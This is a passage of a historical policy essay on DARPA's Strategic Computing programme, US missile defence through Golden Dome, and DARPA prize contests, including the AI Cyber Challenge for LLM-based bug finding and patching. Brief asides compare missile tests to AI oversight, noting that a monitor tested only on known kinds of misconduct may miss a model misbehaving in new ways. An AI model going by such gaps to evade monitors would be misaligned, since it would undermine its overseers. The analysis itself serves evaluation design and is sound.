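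Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had expected this and backed a separate vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University, a converted van called Navlab. By early 1986 the university was testing it at ten centimetres a second. Reporters did not cover Navlab's failures, so the researchers could risk failed tests. DARPA cancelled Martin Marietta's vehicle in the late 1980s, far short of its cross-country goal. Carnegie Mellon kept building Navlabs and later entered DARPA's prize contests for self-driving vehicles.

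### The pilot's assistant and the Navy's planners

The Pilot's Associate was supposed to watch over an aircraft's systems, take spoken commands, revise the mission plan and suggest tactics. Lockheed received $13.2 million for one version and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million for another. Each company agreed to pay half of its development costs, hoping this would help it win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

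In March 1988 Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised a simulated pilot on evasive action. The computing for a 30-minute flight took 180 minutes, but the planners were counting on faster computers by the early 1990s, so this was not a failure. A second demonstration in November 1989 also went well, and the Air Force began turning the prototype into a system that could fly. By about 1991 it was clear that the Air Force would never finish. Later projects used some of what Lockheed had learned about combining expert systems.

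Battle management did better. The plan was for software that would guess an enemy's intentions, simulate possible responses and write the orders for the one the commander chose. The Navy ended up with something much smaller, two expert systems that did useful planning and analysis. At Pearl Harbor, the developers worked in a room near the Pacific Fleet's operations centre and fed their software the same data that the headquarters received. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change.

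The Air Force was closely involved in the Pilot's Associate too, so close contact with users can't explain the difference on its own. The Navy's task was also easier. Its software could run on large computers in a building, it didn't need machine vision, and a slow answer was less likely to be fatal. Expert systems were already fairly good at planning problems of this kind.

### Why the parts did not connect

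Roland and Shiman argue that Strategic Computing failed mainly because its parts never connected. Many of the individual projects worked, but the autonomous vehicle used little of the vision research, and the AI software could not exploit the new parallel computers.

Part of the trouble was that the vision research was supposed to provide technology for the vehicle, but its contracts came later. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology did not receive its vision contract until August 1985, three months after the vehicle's first public run. Starting everything at once was politically sensible, because Congress had paid for applications and would not have waited years for them, but it meant that the applications had to begin with products already on sale.

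The research groups also used different computers, programming languages and conventions. DARPA had deliberately funded many approaches, as the Manhattan Project had done. The Manhattan Project's different methods of making bomb fuel had a common product, but vision programs written for different computers did not. In 1985 Ohlander proposed putting one contractor in each field in charge of combining everyone's work into a single system, which would go to the applications about every two years. He had retired by the time he finished the draft, and DARPA never formally adopted it.

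A more basic problem was that the parallel computers were poorly suited to much of the AI of the 1980s. That AI worked through chains of logical steps, each dependent on the one before, so extra processors did not help much. The computers were good at calculations that divide into thousands of similar pieces, such as simulating the weather.

More stable management might have solved some of these problems, but DARPA had seven directors during the programme, one of them temporary. Kahn and Cooper left in 1985, as did Lynn Conway, the computer scientist Cooper had hired to carry out the plan. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, dismissed the idea that anyone could coordinate such a complex technology and preferred to fund whichever fields were advancing fastest. That was a reasonable way to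 fund research, but it was incompatible with a plan that needed every part to arrive on time.

The ARPA model works well when projects can succeed separately. It suited Strategic Computing badly because the parts of the programme's design depended on each other, and each new temporary manager could change one of them. An alignment programme that needed its training methods, tests and monitoring tools to work together would have to put someone in charge of integrating them for longer than a typical DARPA manager stays.

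### What a billion dollars bought

Supporters of the programme judge it by what it did for computing in general. Roland and Shiman conclude that it met or exceeded its 1983 goals in speech and language. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised 1,000 words in real time with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The programme also funded MOSIS, an existing service that let university researchers design their own chips and have them manufactured. The extra money helped MOSIS keep up with the industry and train many chip designers.

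The case that the programme advanced parallel computing is also fairly strong. Before it began, many engineers doubted that computers with thousands of processors would ever be practical. DARPA paid for several designs and bought the machines for its researchers. The best known was the Connection Machine, from a new company called Thinking Machines. By 1993 Thinking Machines and Intel, which DARPA had also supported, held about two thirds of the commercial market for such computers. But the machines were hard to program, competitors complained of favouritism, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Today's AI models depend on parallel computing, but other agencies and companies were working on it too, so nobody can say how much later it would have arrived without DARPA.

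The boldest claim concerns DART, a program that helped military planners work out how to move troops and supplies. Roland and Shiman report that DART "is said to have" contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything Strategic Computing spent on AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook has a stronger version, in which DARPA stated that DART had more than repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI.

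The claim isn't absurd, since the war cost roughly $60 billion. If a third of Strategic Computing's money went to AI, a saving of about half a per cent would have covered it. But establishing such a saving would require an estimate of what the planners could have done with their old tools, and neither version of the story includes one. The stronger version also relies on the word of the agency that paid for the software. DART was probably useful, but there is no good evidence that it repaid the programme. Because it was a late addition, it is also better evidence for Kahn's view that applications would emerge from the technology than for Cooper's timetable.

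In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding during the same period as Strategic Computing. He wonders what might have happened if the programme had backed networking instead of AI. However, DARPA funded networking through other budgets, and the web's low cost suggests that a lack of money was not holding the web back.

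*ARPA and SCI*, another review of the history, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature. That explanation fits machine vision well, since reliable vision came decades later, from neural networks that learned from huge collections of images on far faster chips. No change of management in 1985 could have supplied those. The explanation fits less well with the programme's failure to connect the technology that did exist, which better management might have prevented.

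### The AI winter and a quiet end

An "AI winter" is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it disappear after promises go unmet. The field had been through one in the 1970s. At a conference in 1984, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, who had both worked in AI during that period, warned that the new enthusiasm would end in another.

Around 1987 the market collapsed for LISP machines, the expensive computers researchers had been buying to run the main AI programming language, as cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up. DARPA had planned to acquire 25 to 40 of the machines a year for its contractors. Two companies that DARPA had paid to write all-purpose expert-system software, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, failed to make it work and went back to their earlier business. Schwartz saw little promise in expert systems and was unwilling to spend more on them.

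Disappointment with AI was only one cause of the cuts to Strategic Computing. Congress had passed a law to force down the deficit, and Reagan protected the Strategic Defense Initiative from the resulting cuts, so they fell more heavily on other programmes, including Strategic Computing. Workstations would have ruined the makers of LISP machines in any case. But AI's supporters had promised a great deal by particular dates, which must have made the field harder to defend when money was short, even though speech recognition was on schedule. If an alignment programme promised a complete solution by a fixed year and missed it, useful work on testing and monitoring could lose its funding in the same way.

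By the early 1990s Stephen Squires, the last of the programme's original managers, was concentrating on a computer that could perform a trillion operations a second. The goal had shifted from machine intelligence to large scientific calculations. In May 1993 GAO criticised DARPA for overemphasising hardware when the software was still too primitive to make the new machines useful. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June, and Squires lost his post that August.

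DARPA did not announce that the programme had missed its goal, and Congress did not ask whether it had. The agency had commissioned Roland and Shiman to write the programme's history, but a new office director withdrew the money because he thought a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help DARPA's enemies. The historians finished the book anyway, though they never got full access to the agency's records. They recommend that Congress require a formal review whenever it pays for a programme on this scale.

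## American missile defence since 1993

The office that ran the Strategic Defense Initiative survived the programme's end, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed it the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. The administration gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles and kept the national shield as a smaller research project. After the Republicans won Congress in 1994, they pressed to deploy the shield. Its goal was now much more modest than Reagan's, as it was meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, or one that Russia or China launched by mistake.

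### Deployment before testing

In 1998 the organisation asked a panel under General Larry Welch, a former head of the Air Force, to review the programme. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the panel found a "rush to failure", with no coherent or realistic plan, and recommended a fundamental restructuring. Congress nevertheless adopted a national policy in 1999 of deploying a limited defence as soon as the technology allowed. The Pentagon usually quoted a price of $12.7 billion, which covered only the years to 2005. *Official Projections of NMD Costs Rise by Billions* (Boese, 2000) reported fuller government estimates of nearly three to five times as much. Two of the first three attempts to hit a target failed, and Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

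George W. Bush took the United States out of the treaty that limited missile defences and ordered a working system by 2004. In 2002, to meet that date, his administration exempted the programme from the Pentagon's "fly before you buy" rule, under which a weapon must pass realistic tests before the armed forces buy it in quantity. The office, now called the Missile Defense Agency, cut its engineering work short and used designs that often existed only as prototypes. It put most of its interceptors into silos before any of the same design had hit a target in a test.

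The argument for the exemption was that North Korea was working on long-range missiles, and a poor defence might be better than none while engineers improved it. But in 15 years the agency made seven major attempts to fix the part of the interceptor that strikes the warhead, and it cancelled the latest in 2019 after the cost had tripled. Defense Department officials later acknowledged that imposed dates and weak oversight had caused many of the design and reliability problems. Apollo's managers also took a large risk to meet a deadline when they flew the whole Saturn V at once, but they did so in a test without a crew, whereas the Missile Defense Agency put its system into service before it had finished testing it.

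### Twenty tests in twenty-five years

The result is the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each is a large rocket that releases a "kill vehicle" about 1.4 metres long. The kill vehicle uses infrared sensors to find the warhead and steers into its path. It can first detect the warhead, and anything travelling with it, about a minute before impact. The American Physical Society expects the system to cost around $90 billion in all.

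By the society's count, the interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. The official count is higher, and people disagree about what counts as a success. When the agency announced a hit in December 2023, American Machinist (2023) reported it as the system's 13th. In 2014 the agency claimed nine hits in 17 tests, while Grego (2014), in *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, counted eight. Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the programme, later helped lead the society's study, so the two unofficial counts aren't independent.

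The agency would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, to make up for misses. Suppose each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of hitting, as in the tests, and that one miss does not make another more likely. Four shots at a warhead would then all miss about 4 per cent of the time (0.45⁴). Against ten warheads, the defence would use 40 of its 44 interceptors and have about a two in three chance of stopping them all (0.96¹⁰). If each missile also released one convincing decoy, the defence could fire only two interceptors at each of the 20 objects, and the chance of stopping all ten warheads would fall to about one in ten.

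Even these figures are probably optimistic, because interceptors that share a design flaw, or that all mistake the same decoy for the warhead, will miss together. Twenty tests are also too few to establish the hit rate, since the record is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about a third and three quarters. The tests covered several designs, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) reports that the first ten used prototype and stand-in parts.

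The tests were also easier than an attack would be:

- Only two used targets that simulated the warheads of intercontinental missiles.
- In every successful test, the agency had chosen a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background.
- When there were decoys, they were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use that difference.
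- The agency has never tested the system against several missiles at once.

The decoy tests have a parallel in AI. A developer who trains a monitor to spot certain kinds of misconduct and then tests it on the same kinds learns little about how it would handle a model that misbehaved in a new way.

The Missile Defense Agency has some good reasons for easy tests. Each one costs $200 million to $300 million, and engineers reasonably start with simple conditions. But after 25 years that explanation has become less convincing. The Navy still tests its Trident missile about five times a year. The agency also states that its tests discourage other countries from building missiles, which gives it a reason to avoid tests it might fail in public. The December 2023 test used an intermediate-range missile as its target, and Northrop Grumman, one of the contractors, describes it as the last test planned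 for the programme.

### What the reviewers concluded

In 2012 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, judged that the system met none of the basic requirements of a cost-effective defence. Their main concern was whether it could tell warheads from decoys in space. They proposed new interceptors and a chain of radars that could watch the objects for longer, so that the defence could shoot, check the result and shoot again. The Pentagon apparently considered starting over infeasible, and made smaller improvements instead.

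GAO found in 2018 that the computer simulations used to fill the gaps between tests often relied on optimistic models of the system's performance. The Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated the Missile Defense Agency's own models of enemy missiles. JASON, a group of scientific advisers, had earlier proposed giving outside laboratories full inside knowledge of the programme so they could look for ways to defeat it. The agency released an unclassified summary of that advice seven years later. Such outside teams would be at least as useful for testing AI models.

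The 2025 study by the American Physical Society examined whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile, or ten launched in quick succession, at any time in the next 15 years. It deliberately left out the much larger Russian and Chinese forces. It concluded that existing systems have low capabilities and that this will probably remain true. The Pentagon's director of testing was more positive in 2024, writing that the system had demonstrated it could defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

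The physicists also accept that the system may provide some protection against the simplest attacks, so the two judgements conflict less than they appear to. The main disagreement is about how long North Korea's attacks would stay simple. In June 2024 North Korea tested a missile that it said carried three warheads and a decoy. The test probably failed, but it shows that North Korea is trying to build missiles for more complex attacks.

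Russia and China have responded too. Vladimir Putin has announced several weapons designed to get past American defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone. China appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos. The physicists think American interceptors gave both countries a reason to expand. That is plausible, but China has other reasons to want a larger arsenal, and nobody can tell how many of the silos it would have built anyway. If the physicists are right, the interceptors have already had a harmful spillover, even though they may not work.

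### Why shorter-range defences work better

The Department of Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2018) listed 86 hits in 105 attempts across all the department's systems that work by collision, including those for shorter ranges. The programme's supporters can cite this total, but the ground-based system had only 10 hits in 18 attempts, so the total is weak evidence of how well American cities are defended.

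Missile defences have also been tested in combat. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and roughly half failed on their own. Of the 60 or so that kept going, about ten struck their targets and perhaps ten more missed by a wide margin. Israeli and American defences therefore seem to have stopped between 60 and 80 per cent of the missiles they faced. This was a success, although Iran had given warning of the attack. By contrast, a congressional investigation found little evidence that American Patriot interceptors had hit more than a few Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

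Shorter-range missiles are easier to intercept, partly because they are slower. Missiles like Iran's travel about 1,000 kilometres at some 3 kilometres a second, while a warhead from North Korea would travel 10,000 kilometres or more at over 7 kilometres a second. Patriot and most of Israel's systems also work inside the atmosphere, where air resistance slows light decoys more than the warhead, making the warhead easier to identify.

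The other difference is how much failure the defender can accept. Stopping 70 per cent of conventional missiles aimed at air bases saves aircraft and lives, but a single nuclear missile that reaches a city could kill a million people. In November 2020 a Navy interceptor designed for shorter-range missiles destroyed an intercontinental-range target, which was a significant result. However, GAO described the test conditions as highly favourable, and light decoys could fool that interceptor too.

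### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile shield, soon renamed Golden Dome. Four months later he said it would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since raised the figure to $185 billion. MeriTalk gives 2035 as the completion date, seven years later than planned.

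The most ambitious part of Golden Dome revives the idea behind SDI's Brilliant Pebbles, interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles during the boost phase. In 2012 the National Academies advised the Pentagon to spend nothing more on defences of this type. Launching satellites has become far cheaper since then, but the system would still be expensive. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, even with very cheap launches. Launches made up less than 5 per cent of the estimated cost of the space layer (see TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*).

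Most of that cost comes from the number of interceptors. If each missile needs two shots, stopping ten missiles at once takes 20 interceptors within range. Because the interceptors keep moving as they orbit, it takes 7,800 of them to keep 20 within range at all times. They also fall out of orbit after about five years, so the government would have to buy roughly 30,000 over two decades. The space layer would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once. North Korea can surely add a missile for less, so the layer would fail the cost test that Paul Nitze set for SDI.

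The number of interceptors needed also depends heavily on the assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* cites the American Physical Society's figures of at least 1,600 interceptors to stop four slower-burning missiles under favourable conditions, and about 40,000 to stop ten fast-burning ones.

Guetlein replied that the budget office was "not estimating what we're building", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*. He may be right, because the two prices seem to cover different periods and possibly different systems. Without the space interceptors, the budget office's estimate falls to $448 billion. But the Pentagon has not published its full design, so outsiders can't check his figure. Guetlein has told Congress that he will not put the space interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable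 (Defense One, 2026). This could be a useful stage gate, but he has not published the price at which he would stop.

By spring 2026 the Space Force had awarded $3.2 billion to 12 companies for work on the space interceptors, which it wants to demonstrate by 2028. The first large Golden Dome tests checked software and the links that pass information from sensors to weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). SpaceX and Northrop Grumman finished further ground tests by August (Mullick, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*, 2026). A replacement for the interceptors in Alaska passed two tests the same summer, after an 18-month delay caused by its motor (Novelly, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, 2026).

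In September Guetlein said that people could control every Golden Dome decision in peacetime, but that the system would become more automatic as a threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome and its short timetable, but they think people are underestimating how much the software will have to decide. In an attack, it would have seconds to match interceptors to missiles and rule out decoys, with no time for a person to approve each shot. David Parnas raised a similar objection in 1985.

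Congress has had trouble following all this. At a hearing on 29 September 2026, a budget office official said that the Golden Dome office had first briefed his agency five days earlier. Senator Angus King concluded that covering the whole country was "not in the cards" (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). Golden Dome's goal has also narrowed, much as SDI's did. In October, the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) described its purpose as defending against rogue attacks and "decapitation" attacks, which target a country's leaders, rather than against every threat.

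### How much of this is capture?

The best evidence of capture is about who controls the tests. The Missile Defense Agency develops the weapons, and its director, Collins, told Congress that it also leads engineering, integration and testing on Golden Dome. The main independent check is the Pentagon's office of operational testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

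GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's space and strategic weapons section fell from 14 posts to three, then recovered to nine by January 2026. The number of weapons programmes the whole office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. Staff told GAO that they now covered weapons outside their expertise. The cuts made capture of missile defence easier, but nobody has shown that this was their purpose. They affected oversight of every kind of weapon, and Hegseth justified them as a way to save money and speed up deliveries.

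Golden Dome's funding weakens another check, because almost all of it has come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending without the other party's votes. For 2027 the administration requested more than $17 billion this way and only $400 million through the annual defence budget, according to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026). Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Budget Data Still Lacking, Impeding Oversight, Appropriators Say* reported that the administration had not supplied budget information that Congress had required by law.

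The evidence on reliance on a single contractor is mixed. Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026), an analyst's commentary, describes SpaceX as building nearly every layer of the shield. A government that relied so heavily on one supplier would find it hard to refuse that supplier's terms. But 12 companies share the awards for space interceptors. Lockheed Martin is the only company building the new ground-based interceptor, but it won that role in April 2024 after competing against another team.

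The evidence on lobbying and local jobs is weaker still. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reported that Senator Jeff Merkley called Golden Dome "a massive giveaway to defense contractors", but this is an opponent's accusation. Supporting it would require comparing votes and contracts with lobbying and the location of the work, and even that could mislead. In May 2017, for example, Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska introduced a bill to add 28 interceptors, many of them for his own state. That suggests local interest, but senators from other states and both parties supported the bill, and North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile that July.

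North Korea probably has more than a dozen missiles that could reach at least part of the continental United States, so a government might pay for some defence against them even without pressure from contractors. The Missile Defense Agency and the Pentagon have also cancelled expensive projects, including a satellite tracking system in 2013 and the redesigned kill vehicle in 2019, which would have been harder if contractors fully controlled the programme. The American Physical Society attributes much of the waste to presidents and political pressure, which pushed projects forward before the Pentagon had examined them properly. Contractors benefited from this but did not necessarily cause it.

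## DARPA's prize challenges, 2004 to 2025

Since 2004, DARPA has run prize challenges for self-driving vehicles, rescue robots and software that repairs other software. In a prize challenge, a government agency sets the test and outsiders build the systems that take it. The Missile Defense Agency, by contrast, runs most of the tests that its own weapons have to pass.

DARPA publishes a task, such as driving across a desert, with an objective measure of success, such as finishing time. It offers a prize, lets almost anyone enter, and usually repeats the contest in a harder form. It does not have to pick a method or a contractor in advance, and if everybody fails it keeps the prize money. The entrants carry the financial risk, and they often duplicate each other's work. The organisers of the Ansari X Prize, a $10 million award for a private spacecraft that one team won in 2004, estimated that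 the 26 entrants had spent more than $100 million in total. The sponsor got this work cheaply, but most of the entrants' money went into craft that never reached space.

### From the desert to city streets

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015. To speed up development, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross about 230 kilometres of the Mojave Desert. None of the 15 finalists completed the course on 13 March 2004. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went farthest, but got stuck on an embankment after less than 12 kilometres. DARPA did not award the prize, and doubled it for the next race.

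On 8 October 2005 five vehicles completed a 212-kilometre desert course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours, and Sandstorm came second, about ten minutes behind. Sandstorm was the same converted military truck as before, so better software, sensors and testing probably explain most of its improvement.

Stanley's method of finding drivable road was the most important technical advance. Its lasers could reliably identify drivable ground only to about 22 metres ahead, which limited its safe speed to roughly 40 kilometres an hour. A camera had a much longer range but could not by itself distinguish road from scrub. Stanley's software therefore learned the appearance of the ground that the lasers had just identified as drivable, and searched the camera image for similar ground up to about 70 metres away. It kept relearning during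 the drive, so it could adjust when the surface changed. Twenty years earlier, shadows and fresh asphalt had caused the vision programs on Strategic Computing's land vehicle to fail. The racing vehicles also had satellite navigation and far faster chips, which no prize could have produced in 1985.

DARPA held the next contest, the Urban Challenge, on 3 November 2007 on the streets of a disused air base in California. The vehicles had six hours to drive about 97 kilometres in traffic while obeying the road rules. Six of the eleven starters finished. Carnegie Mellon won $2 million, Stanford $1 million and Virginia Tech $500,000. DARPA had also given eleven teams up to $1 million each to develop their vehicles, so the contest was partly an ordinary research programme.

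Cuéllar and colleagues cite DARPA's self-driving contest as an example of how publicly funded academic research improved cars. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for the driverless car project it started in 2009. That project became Waymo, which opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, thirteen years after the Urban Challenge. The Urban Challenge lasted a few hours on a closed course, so it included very few of the rare hazards that a taxi meets over millions of kilometres. The armed forces fell far short of their goal for 2015. The races persuaded many engineers that driverless cars were possible and brought together people who later built the industry, but nobody knows how much later the industry would have started without the races.

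### Rescue robots and hacking machines

After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011, DARPA set up the Robotics Challenge, a contest for robots that could work in a disaster. At the final in June 2015, 23 teams guided robots over an unreliable radio link through eight tasks, including driving a car, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Three robots completed all eight. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 and a half minutes and earned $2 million. Its clever design let it kneel and roll on wheels, avoiding much of the walking that made other robots fall, but left the problem of reliable walking unsolved.

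The Cyber Grand Challenge of August 2016 set each entrant against opponents that could respond to it. Seven automatic systems attacked each other's programs and repaired their own over 95 rounds. The winner, Mayhem, came from a Carnegie Mellon spin-off company. According to techyes' *Carnegie Mellon team wins AI security battle royale*, Mayhem had built a large enough lead to win despite system failures that left it with no points in several later rounds. It then played against human hackers and came last. The machines' contest also used artificial programs, which DARPA had commissioned for a special operating system that nobody used for anything else.

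### The AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 DARPA announced a two-year contest to build systems that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to find and repair security flaws in real software. The targets were open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Hospitals, banks and utilities depend on such programs, but their maintainers are often short of money and time. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. ARPA-H, a health research agency, helped to run the contest.

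The judges had to know where the flaws were, so the organisers planted some, mostly modelled on past flaws, in copies of the programs. *SoK*, an analysis of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), explains the scoring. A patch that repaired a flaw earned up to six points, and an input that proved a flaw was real by crashing the program earned up to two. Patches earned more because they save maintainers more work. Teams could also earn a point for correctly judging someone else's bug report, and gain or lose up to seven for linking evidence about the same flaw. Late answers earned less, and teams that made many wrong submissions lost part of their total.

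| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 42 | 7 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found, by DARPA's first count | 1 | 18 |

The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63, which raised the share found from 77 to 86 per cent. The contest explains only part of the large improvement over the semifinal, because commercial AI models also became much better that year.

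The final ran for about 143 hours, during which nobody could touch the systems. Team Atlanta, led by researchers from Georgia Tech, won $4 million with 393 points. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with 219, and Theori, an American and South Korean team, third with 211. Each finalist had already received $2 million for getting through the semifinal.

Team Atlanta won by a wide margin mainly because its system kept running. The second- and third-placed systems stopped after the third and fourth of the seven phases. Theori would have come second if it had not lost 16 points for inaccurate submissions. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom competed, estimate that a system could have reached the top three just by applying basic techniques reliably. One is fuzzing, in which a program feeds altered inputs to other software until that software crashes. In a laboratory test, ordinary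 fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The contest systems found 22 that fuzzing missed, largely because language models could work out what the code was supposed to do.

DARPA's count of 18 real flaws, 11 of them with patches, was provisional. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports that engineers eventually reproduced 27. The affected projects had already fixed some of these, and others did not matter for security. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect any type of error when it processes a file, so they did not treat a crash as a security flaw.

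### What the $152 paid for

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof, patch, judgement of a report or set of linked evidence as a task, so this figure is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and AI models during the final, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws they patched (43 planted and 11 real).

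One good system working alone would cost less, because the teams found many of the same flaws. Trail of Bits (2025) spent $181 per point, or roughly $40,000 in all. These figures exclude the prizes and the engineers' pay over two years.

### The role of the AI companies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for using their models in the final, and Microsoft gave expert advice. Google's security engineers also helped to design the challenges and tested the contest by building their own system, as Google (2024) describes.

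Companies that sell AI models were therefore helping to write a test of what those models could do. The design limited the risk of capture, since teams chose which models to use and a crash counted regardless of which model had caused it. But only one team used an open model in the final. Zhang and colleagues note that the contest gave teams little reason to develop such models, which maintainers could run cheaply themselves.

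### What became of the tools

To accept a prize, teams had to agree to release their systems as open source. Four teams released theirs when DARPA announced the results, and the other three followed. More than six months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported in *OSS-CRS* that all seven were "largely unusable" outside the teams that had built them. Each depended on the contest's cloud computers, which the organisers had shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 of them. Each system was also built as a single piece, so nobody could easily combine one team's bug finder with another's patching software.

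The problem was real, but "largely unusable" may be a little harsh, since three teams had published versions that could run on one machine, and Chin and colleagues were introducing a replacement. Their replacement, OSS-CRS, lets contest systems run on ordinary computers and work together. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took it on in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). Team Atlanta has used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects. FuzzingBrain, another finalist, has found 62 flaws in 26 projects with its own system, and maintainers have fixed 36 of them, according to Woeste. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside $1.4 million for teams that put their tools to work in critical software.

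The contest may have had more influence through the people who took part than through the code they released. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, joined Microsoft with several of its members. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Kim says that the contest influenced everything they have done there. They helped to build MDASH, in which more than 100 specialised AI agents look for flaws, argue about whether they are real and try to prove them. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reported that researchers had used it to find 16 new flaws in Windows. In September 2026 Microsoft offered a preview to selected government agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*). By November MDASH had led to 59 bug reports and 38 accepted fixes for the Linux kernel (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*).

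DARPA wanted the methods to spread, but one of the companies that supported the contest has received much of the benefit, in the form of a commercial product. It is also unclear how much the contest contributed to MDASH, because AI models have improved a great deal since 2025 and other companies have built similar tools. Anthropic, for instance, now sends bug reports from its own scanner to open-source projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*).

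Finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty for many maintainers. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. GitHub and Microsoft tried MDASH on six open-source projects and turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). DARPA's decision to reward patches more than discoveries looks even better now than it did in 2023. Attackers can also use the released systems, and they need only the part that finds flaws.

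### What research on prizes has found

DARPA's contests can't show whether prizes work better than grants, because nobody ran a comparable programme without a prize. Economists have found better evidence in old records and in experiments.

In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied the prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered for farm machinery between 1839 and 1939. Sponsors often offer prizes in fields that are already advancing quickly, which makes the prizes look more effective than they are. But the society chose many of its categories by a fixed rotation, which gave the economists a quasi-experiment. They found that prizes attracted many more entrants and probably improved the quality of patents at the time. Medals mattered more than money, perhaps because farmers bought the machines that won them.

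Zorina Khan's *Inventing Ideas* (2020), a history of patents and prizes, is more sceptical. Khan finds that prize committees were often inconsistent and tended to favour people with good connections. This is a strong argument for objective scoring, but a weaker one against contests that use it.

Programming contests have let researchers study the effect of competition more directly. Kevin Boudreau, Karim Lakhani and Michael Menietti (2016) analysed 755 contests whose organisers had assigned programmers to groups at random. Most programmers did worse when they faced more rivals, but the very best did better. In an earlier study of more than 9,000 software contests, Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) found that extra entrants reduced effort overall but improved the chance of an outstanding answer when nobody knew which approach would work. A sponsor should therefore admit many entrants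 for problems of that kind, but probably not when it needs steady work on a familiar problem.

Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons (2021) tested two ways of dividing prize money in a field experiment with a life sciences company. A single large prize produced more novel ideas than the same sum shared among the ten best entries.

Random assignment makes these results more reliable than a historical comparison. But the tasks were small compared with DARPA's, and the experiments could not show whether a prize can help create an industry. The farm-machinery study covers real inventions over a century, but nobody knows how well its results apply to AI.

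### When a contest works

Scoring has to be easy to carry out and hard to dispute, as it is when organisers time a race in the desert. By contrast, in 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude, and left officials to judge what was practical. They argued for years over whether John Harrison's sea clocks qualified, and Harrison received the last of the money only in 1773.

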